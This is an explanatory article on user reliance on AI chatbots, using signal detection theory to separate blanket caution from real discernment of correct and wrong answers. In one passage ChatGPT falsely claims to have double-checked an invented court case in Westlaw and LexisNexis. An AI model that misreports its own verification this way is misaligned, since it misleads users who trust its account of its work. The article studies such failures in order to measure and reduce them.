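# Blanket skepticism versus targeted discernment in how users trust AI

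## How does caution about AI differ from judging which of its answers are right?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT produce wrong answers in the same fluent prose as right ones. Users can respond with blanket skepticism, which means doubting everything the system produces, or with discernment, which is the ability to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. Many chatbots carry a standing notice that they can make mistakes, which could in principle encourage either response. Counting the errors that people fall for will not show which response a notice encouraged, because both can reduce that count.

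Suppose Marta and Joel ask the same chatbot the same 100 questions, and it gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Each of them accepts four of the wrong answers. Marta rejects four out of every five answers regardless of what they say, while Joel rejects mostly wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct output (80)** | Appropriate: Marta 16, Joel 72 | Under-reliance: Marta 64, Joel 8 |
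| **Wrong output (20)** | Over-reliance: Marta 4, Joel 4 | Appropriate: Marta 16, Joel 16 |

Users over-rely on AI when they accept a wrong output and under-rely on it when they reject a correct one. Research on older kinds of automation has close equivalents, called misuse and disuse. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a widely used review of that research, gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

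The bottom row of the table is identical for Marta and Joel, so a study that looked only at wrong answers would give them the same score. They differ in the top row, which covers the right answers. Of the 20 answers Marta accepts, 4 are wrong. That is the same one-in-five error rate as the chatbot's output as a whole, so her caution has not made the answers she keeps any more reliable. She could have had the same protection by asking a fifth as many questions and believing every reply. Of the 76 answers Joel accepts, about one in 19 is wrong. Marta's policy may still be sensible where accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one, as with a drug dose, but it does not help her tell which answers are wrong.

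Thirty-two of Marta's decisions still fall in the two cells marked appropriate, so a definition of appropriate reliance has to cover more than single decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, follows Schemmer and colleagues in defining it as the "ability to discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice and to act upon that discrimination." Joel has that ability and Marta, on this evidence, does not. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, measures the ability as sensitivity and the general reluctance to accept advice as the criterion.

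The four cells leave out what the person would have concluded alone. If Joel already knew the answer to a question, his agreement with the chatbot may not involve any judgment of it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to answer first, show them the AI's advice, and let them revise. They count the cases in which either the person's first answer or the advice was right, but not both. Dropping a wrong answer for correct advice shows good reliance on the AI, and keeping a correct answer against wrong advice shows good reliance on oneself. Of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, ten use this method and ten use the simpler four cells. The other two follow a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues, which sorts cases by whether the technology's influence helped or harmed, and which labels a switch from a wrong answer to a right one "beneficial over-reliance". That switch is not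 over-reliance in the four-cell sense, so figures from different papers are not always comparable. The four-cell table suits much everyday use of chatbots, since people often ask questions they don't yet have an answer to.

### Trust and reliance

Everything in the table is behavior, whereas Lee and See define trust as an attitude. It is the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They place trust in a sequence borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior, in this case reliance, if circumstances allow.

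Circumstances often prevent people from using an automatic system they trust. An operator may have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. As Raees and Papangelis point out, a person may also be obliged to rely on a system despite having little trust in it. An employee whose firm has replaced its help desk with a chatbot is in roughly that position.

A trust questionnaire therefore cannot replace a record of which answers people accepted. Researchers also cannot tell much about people's discernment from how much trust they report or how many answers they accept. Joel accepts 76 answers out of 100. A person who accepted 76 at random would accept about 61 correct answers and 15 wrong ones, and might report as much trust in the chatbot as Joel does.

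### Doubting, checking and using

Studies of chatbots often skip a step between attitude and behavior. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research on people who get false but plausible answers from AI while trying to finish a task. They distinguish skepticism (recognizing that a response may be inaccurate or need checking), verification (checking it against another source), and reliance (whether the response affects the person's decision).

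An employee asks her company's chatbot how many days of leave she can carry into next year, and it answers twelve. That seems high to her, but the policy document is forty pages long and her manager wants the form in ten minutes, so she writes down twelve without checking. She doubts the answer but relies on it completely. An observer who saw only the form would conclude that she had believed the chatbot and might recommend a stronger warning, although she was already skeptical.

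Even if she had opened the document, the check could have failed, because she might have found last year's edition or misread the clause. Blanchard and colleagues therefore distinguish attempted verification from successful verification. She might also have rejected the answer out of suspicion, without finding a specific error, as Marta does with most of what she reads.

The source used to check a chatbot's answer has to be independent of the chatbot. In May 2023 the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog a ChatGPT reply about an invented court case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. The reply included an apology and a claim that ChatGPT had double-checked and that the case could be found in Westlaw and LexisNexis, legal databases it could not access. A user who took that reply as verification would have become more confident that the case was real.

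Skepticism in this sense concerns a particular response and need not extend to every response. Blanchard and colleagues describe two ways it can arise. The reader may notice a problem in the output, such as an implausible figure, a contradiction, or a conflict with what they already know. Or the reader may know that certain kinds of content, such as citations, numbers and policy provisions, are wrong more often or that errors in them matter more. This knowledge helps the reader decide what to doubt even when the answer looks sound.

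### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Two decades ago, Lee and See provided terms for this kind of targeted doubt in work on autopilots and factory controllers. They describe three aspects of how well a person's trust matches a system's capability.

Calibration is the match in level. On a graph with capability along the bottom and trust up the side, well-calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Above the diagonal is overtrust, which leads to misuse; below it is what Lee and See call distrust, which leads to disuse. (Statisticians and AI developers also speak of calibration when the confidence stated with a set of answers agrees with how often those answers are right. That is a property of the stated confidence, whatever the user makes of it.)

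Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. It is poor when capability varies widely but trust hardly changes. Specificity concerns what the trust applies to. Functional specificity is high when a person trusts each function or mode of a system according to how well it works, and low when they have a single level of trust for the whole system. Temporal specificity applies the same idea to time and situation, and is high when trust follows capability from moment to moment.

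A user can become more cautious about AI without getting better at judging which of its answers are right. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot is right 95% of the time when it translates and 65% of the time when it cites court cases. A user who asks for both equally often expects it to be right 80% of the time, whatever the request. He is perfectly calibrated on average, but his resolution is zero because he expects the same accuracy from both tasks. He overtrusts the citations by 15 points and undertrusts the translations by 15. After a warning, he lowers his expectation to 70% for both. He now overtrusts the citations by 5 points and undertrusts the translations by 25, so the two errors still total 30 points. The warning has made him safer with citations and worse with translations, but his resolution is still zero.

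If he then learns the true figures for each task, he can focus his checking where errors are most common, but he still won't know which 35 of the next 100 citations are wrong. Discernment, as measured in the table of Marta and Joel, is temporal specificity applied to each answer. This is harder with a chatbot than with the machines Lee and See had in mind, because a pilot can learn an autopilot's modes, while a chatbot's reliability can change from one sentence to the next with no sign on the screen.

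### Trust and distrust together

In Lee and See's graph, distrust is too little trust. In an older paper from organizational research, *Trust and distrust*, Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998) treated distrust as a separate dimension and argued that people can both trust and distrust the same partner at once. They described low trust as an absence of hope and confidence, and high distrust as active suspicion and watchfulness, so a person can be low in trust without being high in distrust.

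In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) apply the four combinations of high and low trust and distrust to a chatbot. A person who has never used one has no grounds for either attitude. After seeing it write good poems, the person trusts it and feels little distrust, and may then believe the scientific references it supplies. A user who has been let down by false references feels distrust and little trust, and may avoid the chatbot or double-check everything it writes, including poems. A user with high trust and high distrust lets the chatbot write poems but always double-checks its references. Scharowski and colleagues consider this last combination the most desirable.

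Measuring distrust separately can also make a high trust score easier to interpret. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), a paper by psychologists at Paderborn University, points out that such a score may come from someone who has judged the system's abilities accurately or from someone unable to judge them at all. Some distrust alongside the trust would suggest that the person is paying attention.

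Schoorman and colleagues object to the second axis because they hold that trust is specific to a domain, as Saunders, Dietz and Thornhill recount in *Trust and distrust*, a study of British local government employees. Someone can trust a colleague's research and dread the same colleague's presentations, and a single scale, applied once to each, describes this well. The objection has some force against the chatbot example, since poems and references are different tasks and functional specificity already covers the difference. A better case for two dimensions would be a user who has the chatbot draft the references, because it is quick and mostly right, but looks up every one.

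The evidence does not settle whether trust and distrust are separate attitudes or opposite ends of one scale. Saunders and colleagues had 56 employees sort cards naming their feelings about changes at work, and found little sign of trust and distrust occurring together, though interviews suggested that employees attach different expectations to each. In questionnaires about AI, trust items and distrust items tend to form separate groups. But the distrust items are also the negatively worded ones, and Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that wording alone can produce this split. The dispute matters less than one might expect for the difference between Marta and Joel, because on either account a person can use a tool and still watch it for errors. Watching improves discernment only if it leads the person to reject wrong answers more often than right ones.

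### General warnings and specific labels

The notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is a general warning that appears with every answer, correct or wrong, so seeing it doesn't change the probability that a particular answer is wrong. If 20% of all answers are wrong, then 20% of the answers shown with the notice are wrong.

A specific label marks a particular item or passage, such as the words the model is least certain about. Suppose an interface labels 12 of the 20 wrong answers and, mistakenly, 8 of the 80 correct ones. Then 60 percent of the labeled answers are wrong, compared with 10 percent of the unlabeled ones. Even a user who knew nothing about the subject could do better than chance by following the labels. But a person or program has to find the likely errors first. A general warning doesn't require this, and Blanchard and colleagues count it among the easiest measures for an organization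 to deploy.

Some warnings fall between general caution and judging individual answers, because they name a kind of content where the system tends to fail. An earlier ChatGPT notice appears to do this: "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Willison called it clearly inadequate, chiefly because it gave no hint that the system would invent further details to support a false claim. It was also hardly more specific than its successor, since nearly all questions concern people, places, or facts. A warning that the system often invents court citations would at least help a lawyer know what to check.

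A general notice could still improve discernment indirectly by prompting people to check answers, since checking does separate right answers from wrong ones. For this to work, the reader has to notice the warning, doubt the answer, look it up somewhere reliable, find the error and act on it. The employee with the leave form doubted the answer but went no further. Trials of chatbot notices could measure how far users get in practice.

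## How does signal detection theory separate caution from discernment?

Signal detection theory treats a yes-or-no judgment as depending on both how different the evidence looks when the right answer is yes rather than no, and how much evidence the person wants before saying yes. Psychologists first used the theory to study perception, for example when a listener has to decide whether a faint tone has sounded. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes how it later helped explain disagreements among radiologists. In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America noted that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, which the profession found disturbing and could not explain. Part of the explanation was that some radiologists needed less evidence than others before they reported disease, so two of them could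 disagree about a patient even if they read the X-ray equally well.

### Two curves and a cut-off

With a chatbot, the two kinds of case are correct answers and wrong ones. Suppose each answer gives the reader an impression of how likely it is to be right, which we can score as a number. Correct answers score higher on average, but some score lower than wrong ones, because a true answer can sound odd and an invented court case can sound ordinary. A graph of how often each score occurs therefore has two overlapping bell curves, with the wrong answers centered to the left of the correct ones. In the standard version of the theory, both curves are normal distributions with the same standard deviation.

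The reader sets a cut-off along the horizontal axis and accepts every answer that scores above it. The hit rate, H, is the proportion of correct answers the reader accepts, shown by the area under the correct curve to the right of the cut-off. The false-alarm rate, F, is the proportion of wrong answers the reader accepts, shown by the same area under the wrong curve. Moving the cut-off to the right lowers both rates. To accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, the reader needs curves that overlap less.

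Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the cut-off, in the same units. It is positive when the cut-off is to the right of the midpoint, so a higher c means more skepticism.

Nobody can observe the curves directly, but a researcher can work out both distances from the two rates. The function z turns a proportion into a position on a normal curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation higher, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.31) is about −0.5. The formulas are:

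d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

z(H) is how far the cut-off lies to the left of the correct peak, and z(F) is how far it lies to the left of the wrong peak. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) gives the distance between the peaks. Their average is how far the cut-off lies to the left of the midpoint between the peaks, and the minus sign makes the value positive for skeptical users.

Marta rejected four out of five answers regardless of content, so her hit rate and false-alarm rate were both 20%. Her d′ is 0 and her c is 0.84. Joel accepted 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 2.1 and a c of −0.2.

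Researchers define the signal differently. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, use true news, so a higher c again means more skepticism. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who supervise AI and treat errors as the signal, so a hit is a caught error. Switching between these conventions leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that some authors omit the minus sign from the formula for c, which also reverses its sign.

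### The ROC curve

Each user is a point on a graph of hit rate against false-alarm rate. If the user's cut-off moves while the two bell curves stay fixed, the point traces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Its equation is H = Φ(z(F) + d′), where Φ is the inverse of z and turns a position back into a proportion.

When d′ is 0, the line is a straight diagonal, and Marta is on it. As d′ increases, the line bows toward the top left corner, where a user would accept every correct answer and no wrong ones. A warning that only makes people more cautious moves them down and to the left along the same line, while better discernment moves them to a higher line.

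The area under the line equals the proportion of times the user would pick the correct answer from a pair with one correct and one wrong, as Landy explains in the handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory*. That proportion is 50% at a d′ of 0, 76% at 1 and 92% at 2.

Instructions can change how cautious people are without making them more discerning. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which instructions about the meaning of reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict, but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. Similarly, in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), changes to an AI model's standing instructions affected how readily it refused requests more than how well it separated unsafe requests from safe ones. These findings give some reason to expect that telling users to be careful will mostly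 affect their response bias, c, though neither is about people reading a chatbot's answers.

Benk and Miller (*Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, 2026) found that the two measures diverged in people working with AI. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether each set contained a particular theme. Some participants had no help. Others saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with explanations, or with tools for exploring alternatives. A final group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

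The criterion was 0.19 to 0.34 lower in all three groups that saw recommendations than in the group without help. Neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups, so measuring only accuracy would have missed the change. Knowledge of the task predicted d′ but had no effect on the criterion.

The signal in this experiment was the presence of a theme, so the lower criterion means that people were more willing to report one. It does not show that they were more willing to accept whatever the AI recommended. Each person judged only 20 sets, ten of them as training, so the experiment could have missed a small difference in d′.

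### A warning applied to 1,000 answers

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them correct. The user has some discernment (d′ = 1) and is fairly trusting (c = −0.5). Rearranging the two formulas gives z(H) = d′/2 − c = 1 and z(F) = −d′/2 − c = 0. The user therefore accepts 84% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones.

A warning now moves c to 0 and changes nothing else, so both z values fall by half a standard deviation and the rates drop to 69% and 31%. The last row of the table shows what would happen if d′ rose to 2 instead, with c still at −0.5.

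| | d′ | c | Correct answers accepted (of 900) | Wrong answers accepted (of 100) | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 1 | −0.5 | 757 | 50 | 6.2% |
| More caution | 1 | 0 | 622 | 31 | 4.7% |
| More discernment | 2 | −0.5 | 840 | 31 | 3.5% |

The warning and the gain in discernment prevent the same number of errors, but the warned user accepts 135 fewer correct answers than before, while the more discerning user accepts 83 more.

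The warning has some value beyond making the user accept fewer answers. Unlike Marta, this user has a little discernment, so the answers below her new cut-off are wrong more often than those above it. The error rate among the answers she accepts therefore drops from 6.2% to 4.7%. Researchers who reported only that drop could easily mistake it for better discernment.

### When general caution pays

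The warned user rejects 135 more correct answers and accepts 19 fewer wrong ones. She is better off only if accepting a wrong answer harms her more than about seven times as much as rejecting a correct one. If the chatbot is right 99% of the time, the same shift in c makes her reject 148 more correct answers and accept two fewer wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer then has to be about 77 times as harmful before the warning helps her. If the chatbot is right only half the time, the shift helps her even when the two mistakes are equally harmful.

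The best cut-off follows from the same considerations. An answer that scores exactly at the cut-off should be a toss-up, with the expected cost of accepting it equal to the expected cost of rejecting it. In the standard model, the height of the correct curve divided by the height of the wrong curve, at a distance c from the midpoint, is e raised to the power c × d′. The toss-up occurs where this ratio equals the odds that an answer is wrong multiplied by the relative cost of accepting a wrong one. Taking logarithms gives:

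c* = ln[(P(wrong) / P(correct)) × (cost of false acceptance / cost of false rejection)] / d′

Landy derives the same rule but measures the cut-off from the peak of the left-hand curve, which adds d′/2 to the result.

Suppose the two mistakes are equally bad, the chatbot is right 90% of the time and the user's d′ is 1. Then c* is −2.2, and the best policy is to accept all but seven or eight of the 1,000 answers. She would make the right decision 901 times, compared with 900 if she accepted everything without reading it, 807 with her original cut-off and 691 with her cut-off after the warning. For low-stakes questions to a mostly reliable chatbot, a user with modest discernment does worse by second-guessing it.

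High stakes reverse this. If accepting a wrong answer is 100 times as bad as rejecting a correct one, as it might be with a drug dose, c* rises to 2.4. The user then accepts about 25 of 900 correct answers and almost no wrong ones. This amounts to giving up on the chatbot for that purpose, and she is right to do so because she is poor at telling correct answers from wrong ones. With a d′ of 2 and the same stakes, c* is 1.2, and she can accept 377 correct answers and one or two wrong ones.

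General caution is also reasonable when checking individual answers would take too long or cost too much. A user who can't check loses one of the main ways to improve her discernment, and may only be able to adjust her cut-off. This assumes that she can do without the answers she rejects. If she has to look up a replacement for each one, a false rejection also wastes the time or money spent on the lookup, so a slow or expensive lookup is a reason to accept more answers.

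The case for a warning weakens as chatbots improve, because the formula includes the odds of error. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. At 96% accuracy, moving c from −0.5 to 0 is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is at least about 19 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. At 98%, the threshold rises to about 38 times.

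The same five models averaged 86% when Kelly and colleagues required them to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. This lower figure measures consistency, not the chance that a particular answer is right, so it does not belong in the formula for someone reading a single reply. It matters more to a company that sends a model the same kind of request every day and needs every reply to be correct.

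Neither figure is an everyday error rate. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so errors are more common in the test than among easy questions generally. Professional questions about law or medicine, however, may be much harder than any in the test. Because 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, a user who mostly asks about pictures faces different odds of error from one who mostly asks about text, and should set a different cut-off.

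People are not very good at setting the best cut-off, even when they know the odds. Landy reports that they typically move it in the right direction but not far enough, and that they do especially badly when one kind of case is much rarer than the other. A good chatbot's wrong answers are much rarer than its right ones. If users behave like the participants in those experiments, they will reject too many answers when little is at stake and too few when a lot is. Much of this evidence comes from perception experiments in which participants knew the odds or could learn them over many trials, whereas most chatbot users have no figures for how often the chatbot is wrong.

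### Why a constant notice carries no information about particular answers

When a warning appears on only some items, a person has a reason to use more than one cut-off. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, describe how a factory inspector with an automatic alarm should set these cut-offs. The inspector calculates one from the odds of a defect when the alarm is on and another from the odds when it is off. An inspector who uses the same cut-off in both cases is ignoring the alarm. The students in their experiments used different cut-offs, but the gap between them was usually smaller than it should have been.

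The same calculation applies to a label on a chatbot's answers. In the earlier example, an interface labeled 12 of 20 wrong answers and 8 of 80 correct ones. Suppose the user has a d′ of 1 within each group, and accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a correct one. Her best criterion is then 0.4 for labeled answers and −2.2 for unlabeled ones, so she should require much stronger evidence before accepting a labeled answer.

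When the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" appears under all 100 answers, the odds of error are still 20 to 80 for each one, so the same cut-off, −1.4, applies to all of them. If the user already knew how often the chatbot was wrong, she would have calculated the same cut-off without the notice.

If she did not know, the notice could still improve her choice of cut-off. Someone who believes a chatbot is right 99% of the time and then learns the true figure is 90% should raise c by 2.4 if her d′ is 1. But "can make mistakes" is true both of a chatbot that is wrong once in ten answers and of one that is wrong once in ten thousand, so she can't work out from the notice how far to raise c.

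A constant notice can improve discernment only indirectly, for instance by prompting checks. Suppose the user in the 1,000-answer example responds to it by checking a random fifth of the answers, and every check gives the right result. She would accept 786 correct answers and 40 wrong ones, compared with 757 and 50 before. Her measured d′ would rise from 1 to 1.4, while c would hardly change. Checking the answers she was least sure of would probably help more. If the notice only made her uneasy, she would accept fewer answers, both correct and wrong.

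### Where the model is too simple

The formulas assume that the two bell curves have the same spread, which Stanislaw and Todorov consider particularly doubtful. A chatbot's wrong answers might well vary more than its correct ones, from absurd to convincing. Suppose the wrong-answer curve is twice as wide as the correct-answer curve, and its peak is lower by two of the correct-answer curve's standard deviations. A user whose cut-off is at the wrong-answer peak accepts 98% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, for a measured d′ of 2. If she becomes more cautious and moves her cut-off to the correct-answer peak, the rates fall to 50% and 16%, and her measured d′ falls to 1, as if her discernment had halved, although only her cut-off has moved.

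Researchers cannot detect unequal spreads from a single pair of rates. They can detect them by asking people to rate their confidence that each answer is correct, not just whether they accept it. Each step on the rating scale serves as a separate cut-off and adds a point to the ROC curve. If the spreads are equal, the points fall on a straight line with a slope of 1 once both rates are converted to z values.

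Ratings also record some of what a yes-or-no choice leaves out. A user may accept half of a long answer, ask the chatbot to try again, or check the answer before deciding. The model cannot represent these responses unless the researcher divides the answer into individual claims or treats checking as a separate decision.

Rates of exactly 0% or 100% cause a practical problem because their z values are infinite. A user who accepts none of the eight wrong answers in an experiment, and some of the correct ones, would have an infinite d′. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each count of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. This problem will often arise in studies of accurate chatbots unless researchers plant extra errors, because an ordinary sample of answers contains so few.

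The model also assumes that everything the reader notices adds up to one number, which she compares with one cut-off. But people may have different standards for different content. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, divide judgments of true and false information into three parts. Two correspond to discernment and the overall criterion. The third, which they call myside bias, is a tendency to accept information more readily when it fits one's existing views.

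Analyzing answers a person likes together with answers she dislikes can hide her bias and understate her discernment. Suppose she has good discernment on every topic, with a d′ of 2, but applies a looser standard to answers she likes (c = −1) than to answers she dislikes (c = 1). If half the answers in a study are of each kind and the researcher analyzes them together, she will appear to have no bias, with a c of 0, and mediocre discernment, with a d′ of about 1.3.

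## How can a study tell better discernment from more caution?

To tell better discernment from more caution, a study has to record how often people accept correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Many studies report other measures. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of people's final decisions and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI. Thirteen measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance.

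### Accuracy, agreement and trust

Accuracy can rise because people follow the AI more often, with little change in their ability to spot its mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people an AI's advice on whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. The advice was right 75% of the time. People who saw only the advice made the right decision 61.8% of the time. Those who also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photos and from the technical details, with explanations, were right 66.9% of the time.

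The better-informed group accepted more of the correct advice (77.4%, compared with 67.8%), but it also accepted more of the wrong advice (64.6%, compared with 56.2%). In signal detection terms, its d′ was 0.38 rather than 0.31, and its c was −0.56 rather than −0.31. The extra information mainly made people less cautious, which helped because the AI was right 75% of the time. Either group would have been more accurate if it had accepted all the advice. If the AI had been right only 25% of the time, the same acceptance rates would have made the better-informed group less accurate than the other group (45.9%, compared with 49.8%).

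Accuracy can also stay level while caution changes, as in the word-puzzle experiment by Benk and Miller. Only the designs with an AI recommendation lowered people's criterion significantly. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had a criterion close to that of people working alone. Those who got a recommendation, with or without an explanation, also lowered their criterion from the training rounds to the test rounds, so an average over the whole session would have hidden part of the change.

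Agreement and switching rates don't account for whether the AI was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all decisions that match the AI's, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. If a warning cuts the switch fraction from 60% to 40%, people may be rejecting more bad advice, more good advice, or both. The agreement fraction also includes cases in which people had already reached the AI's answer on their own.

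Self-reports don't even measure agreement well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations was 0.425, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behavior. Satisfaction is also an unreliable guide. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people found an AI search tool more satisfying than ordinary search even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

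### The difference score

Researchers who study misinformation often subtract people's average belief in false items from their average belief in true ones. For a chatbot, the equivalent is the percentage of correct answers accepted minus the percentage of wrong answers accepted. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), a study in three countries, uses a score of this kind and argues that a person cannot inflate it by rating every claim as accurate. Such a person does score zero, but smaller changes in caution affect the score, as the table shows for a user whose d′ is always 1.

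| c | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 93% | 69% | 24 |
| −0.5 | 84% | 50% | 34 |
| 0 | 69% | 31% | 38 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 16% | 34 |
| 1 | 31% | 7% | 24 |

A warning that moves the cut-off c from −0.5 to 0 raises the score from 34 to 38 points with no gain in discernment. A more trusting user who moves from −1 to 0 gains 14 points, also without becoming more discerning. The score peaks when the cut-off is midway between the two bell curves, so a warning that makes an already cautious user more cautious will lower her score even if her discernment hasn't changed.

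Rating scales add another source of error. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, calculated how much higher hypothetical raters with the same discernment (a d′ of 1) would rate true headlines than false ones on a scale from 1 to 7. The average difference was 0.997 points for raters who used the whole scale, 1.184 for more cautious raters, and 2.180 for raters who mostly gave 1s and 7s. The raters who mostly gave 1s and 7s were no more cautious than those who used the whole scale.

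Higham and colleagues recommend the area under the ROC curve, which varied by only 0.019 across the three cases. Whether an intervention seems to work can depend on the measure used. For one fake-news game that had appeared to improve discernment, they found no significant increase in the area under the curve.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Studies that ask people to answer before they see the AI's advice can report two fractions devised by Schemmer and colleagues:

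Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers changed to match correct advice / all wrong first answers followed by correct advice

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct first answers kept against wrong advice / all correct first answers followed by wrong advice

RAIR is the hit rate for these disagreements, and 1 − RSR is the false-alarm rate. The usual signal detection formulas then give d′ = z(RAIR) + z(RSR) and c = ½[z(RSR) − z(RAIR)]. More caution raises RSR and lowers RAIR, while better discernment can raise both.

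Suppose a user gets correct advice after 40 wrong first answers and wrong advice after 20 correct ones. She switches in 28 of the 40 cases and keeps her answer in 12 of the 20, for a RAIR of 70% and an RSR of 60%. After a warning, she switches in 20 of the 40 and keeps her answer in 16 of the 20, so her RAIR falls to 50% and her RSR rises to 80%. A paper that reported only RSR would present the warning as a success. But her d′ barely changes, from 0.78 to 0.84, while c rises from −0.14 to 0.42. She also gets 36 final answers right instead of 40.

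A d′ calculated this way measures something slightly different from one calculated from all the chatbot's answers. Because RAIR comes from questions the person first got wrong and RSR from questions she first got right, she can do well on both by knowing when she was guessing, even if she notices nothing about the advice. The fractions also leave out cases where the chatbot repeats the user's mistake, which may be especially hard to catch. And having to give a first answer may make people more critical of the advice.

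A significant rise in RAIR without a significant fall in RSR is weak evidence of better discernment. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, describe this pattern in an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues on explanations that show which features of a case influenced the AI. Such experiments usually include less wrong advice than correct advice, so a real fall in RSR is easier to miss.

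Mishra and colleagues compared people who saw explanations with people who didn't. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice significantly, from 69.9% to 74.6%. Acceptance of wrong advice also rose, from 60.0% to 62.3%, but this increase was not significant. They then tested whether the two increases differed and found no significant difference. A claim of better discernment requires this last test, called a test of interaction. In a probit regression, which works in z values, the interaction is the change in d′.

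None of these measures shows whether a change in caution was worthwhile. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) addresses this by comparing people's payoffs with those of a rational decision-maker facing the same task. It separately measures the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to tell cases apart.

### A quiz with hallucinated answers

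In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin measured sensitivity and bias toward a chatbot's false answers. They gave 196 students a difficult quiz of 30 multiple-choice questions. 76 students worked alone, 68 used a simulated chatbot with a neutral tone, and 52 used one that added polite phrases such as "with respect". The chatbot answered 21 questions correctly and hallucinated answers to the other nine. For example, when asked who designed Hearst Castle, it might name the real architect, Julia Morgan, or an invented Italian immigrant. One of the four options always matched the hallucination, so the researchers could see when a student had accepted it.

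Students scored 39% alone, 68% with the neutral chatbot and 69% with the polite one. Pak and colleagues report hit and false-alarm rates of 64% and 25% for the neutral chatbot, and 62% and 20% for the polite one. They measured discernment with A′, which runs from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect), and caution with B″, which runs from −1 (accepting) to 1 (cautious), instead of using d′ and c. A′ was 0.79 with the neutral chatbot and 0.80 with the polite one, and B″ was 0.10 and 0.20. Both differences were significant, and they concluded that politeness made students slightly more discerning and more cautious.

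The published rates fit the quiz scores if both are shares of all 30 questions, but not if they are shares of the 21 correct answers and the nine hallucinations. A student who accepted 62% of the correct answers and 20% of the hallucinations could get at most about 67% of the quiz right, even if she found the right answer every time she rejected a hallucination, but the polite group averaged 69%. If the rates are shares of all 30 questions, students accepted 91% of the neutral chatbot's correct answers and 83% of its hallucinations, compared with 89% and 67% for the polite chatbot.

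These averages give a d′ (discernment) of 0.40 with the neutral chatbot and 0.77 with the polite one, and a c (caution) of −1.17 and −0.82. Politeness still went with more discernment and more caution, but both groups were much more trusting than the published bias scores suggest. The added caution alone would have widened the gap between the two acceptance rates from 8 points to about 11, but the gap with the polite chatbot was 22 points.

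Students' ratings of their trust in the chatbot did not differ significantly between the two versions, so a trust questionnaire would have missed the effect. But those who used the polite version found the quiz more mentally demanding. Pak and colleagues suggest that these students paid closer attention to the answers, perhaps partly because a polite chatbot was new to them.

### Choosing the test items

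A study that includes only wrong answers cannot distinguish Joel from Marta, and the same problem affects other outcomes. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* measures belief in both true and false claims, but willingness to share only false ones. That is useful for estimating how much misinformation people would spread, but if willingness to share fell, people might be sharing less of everything.

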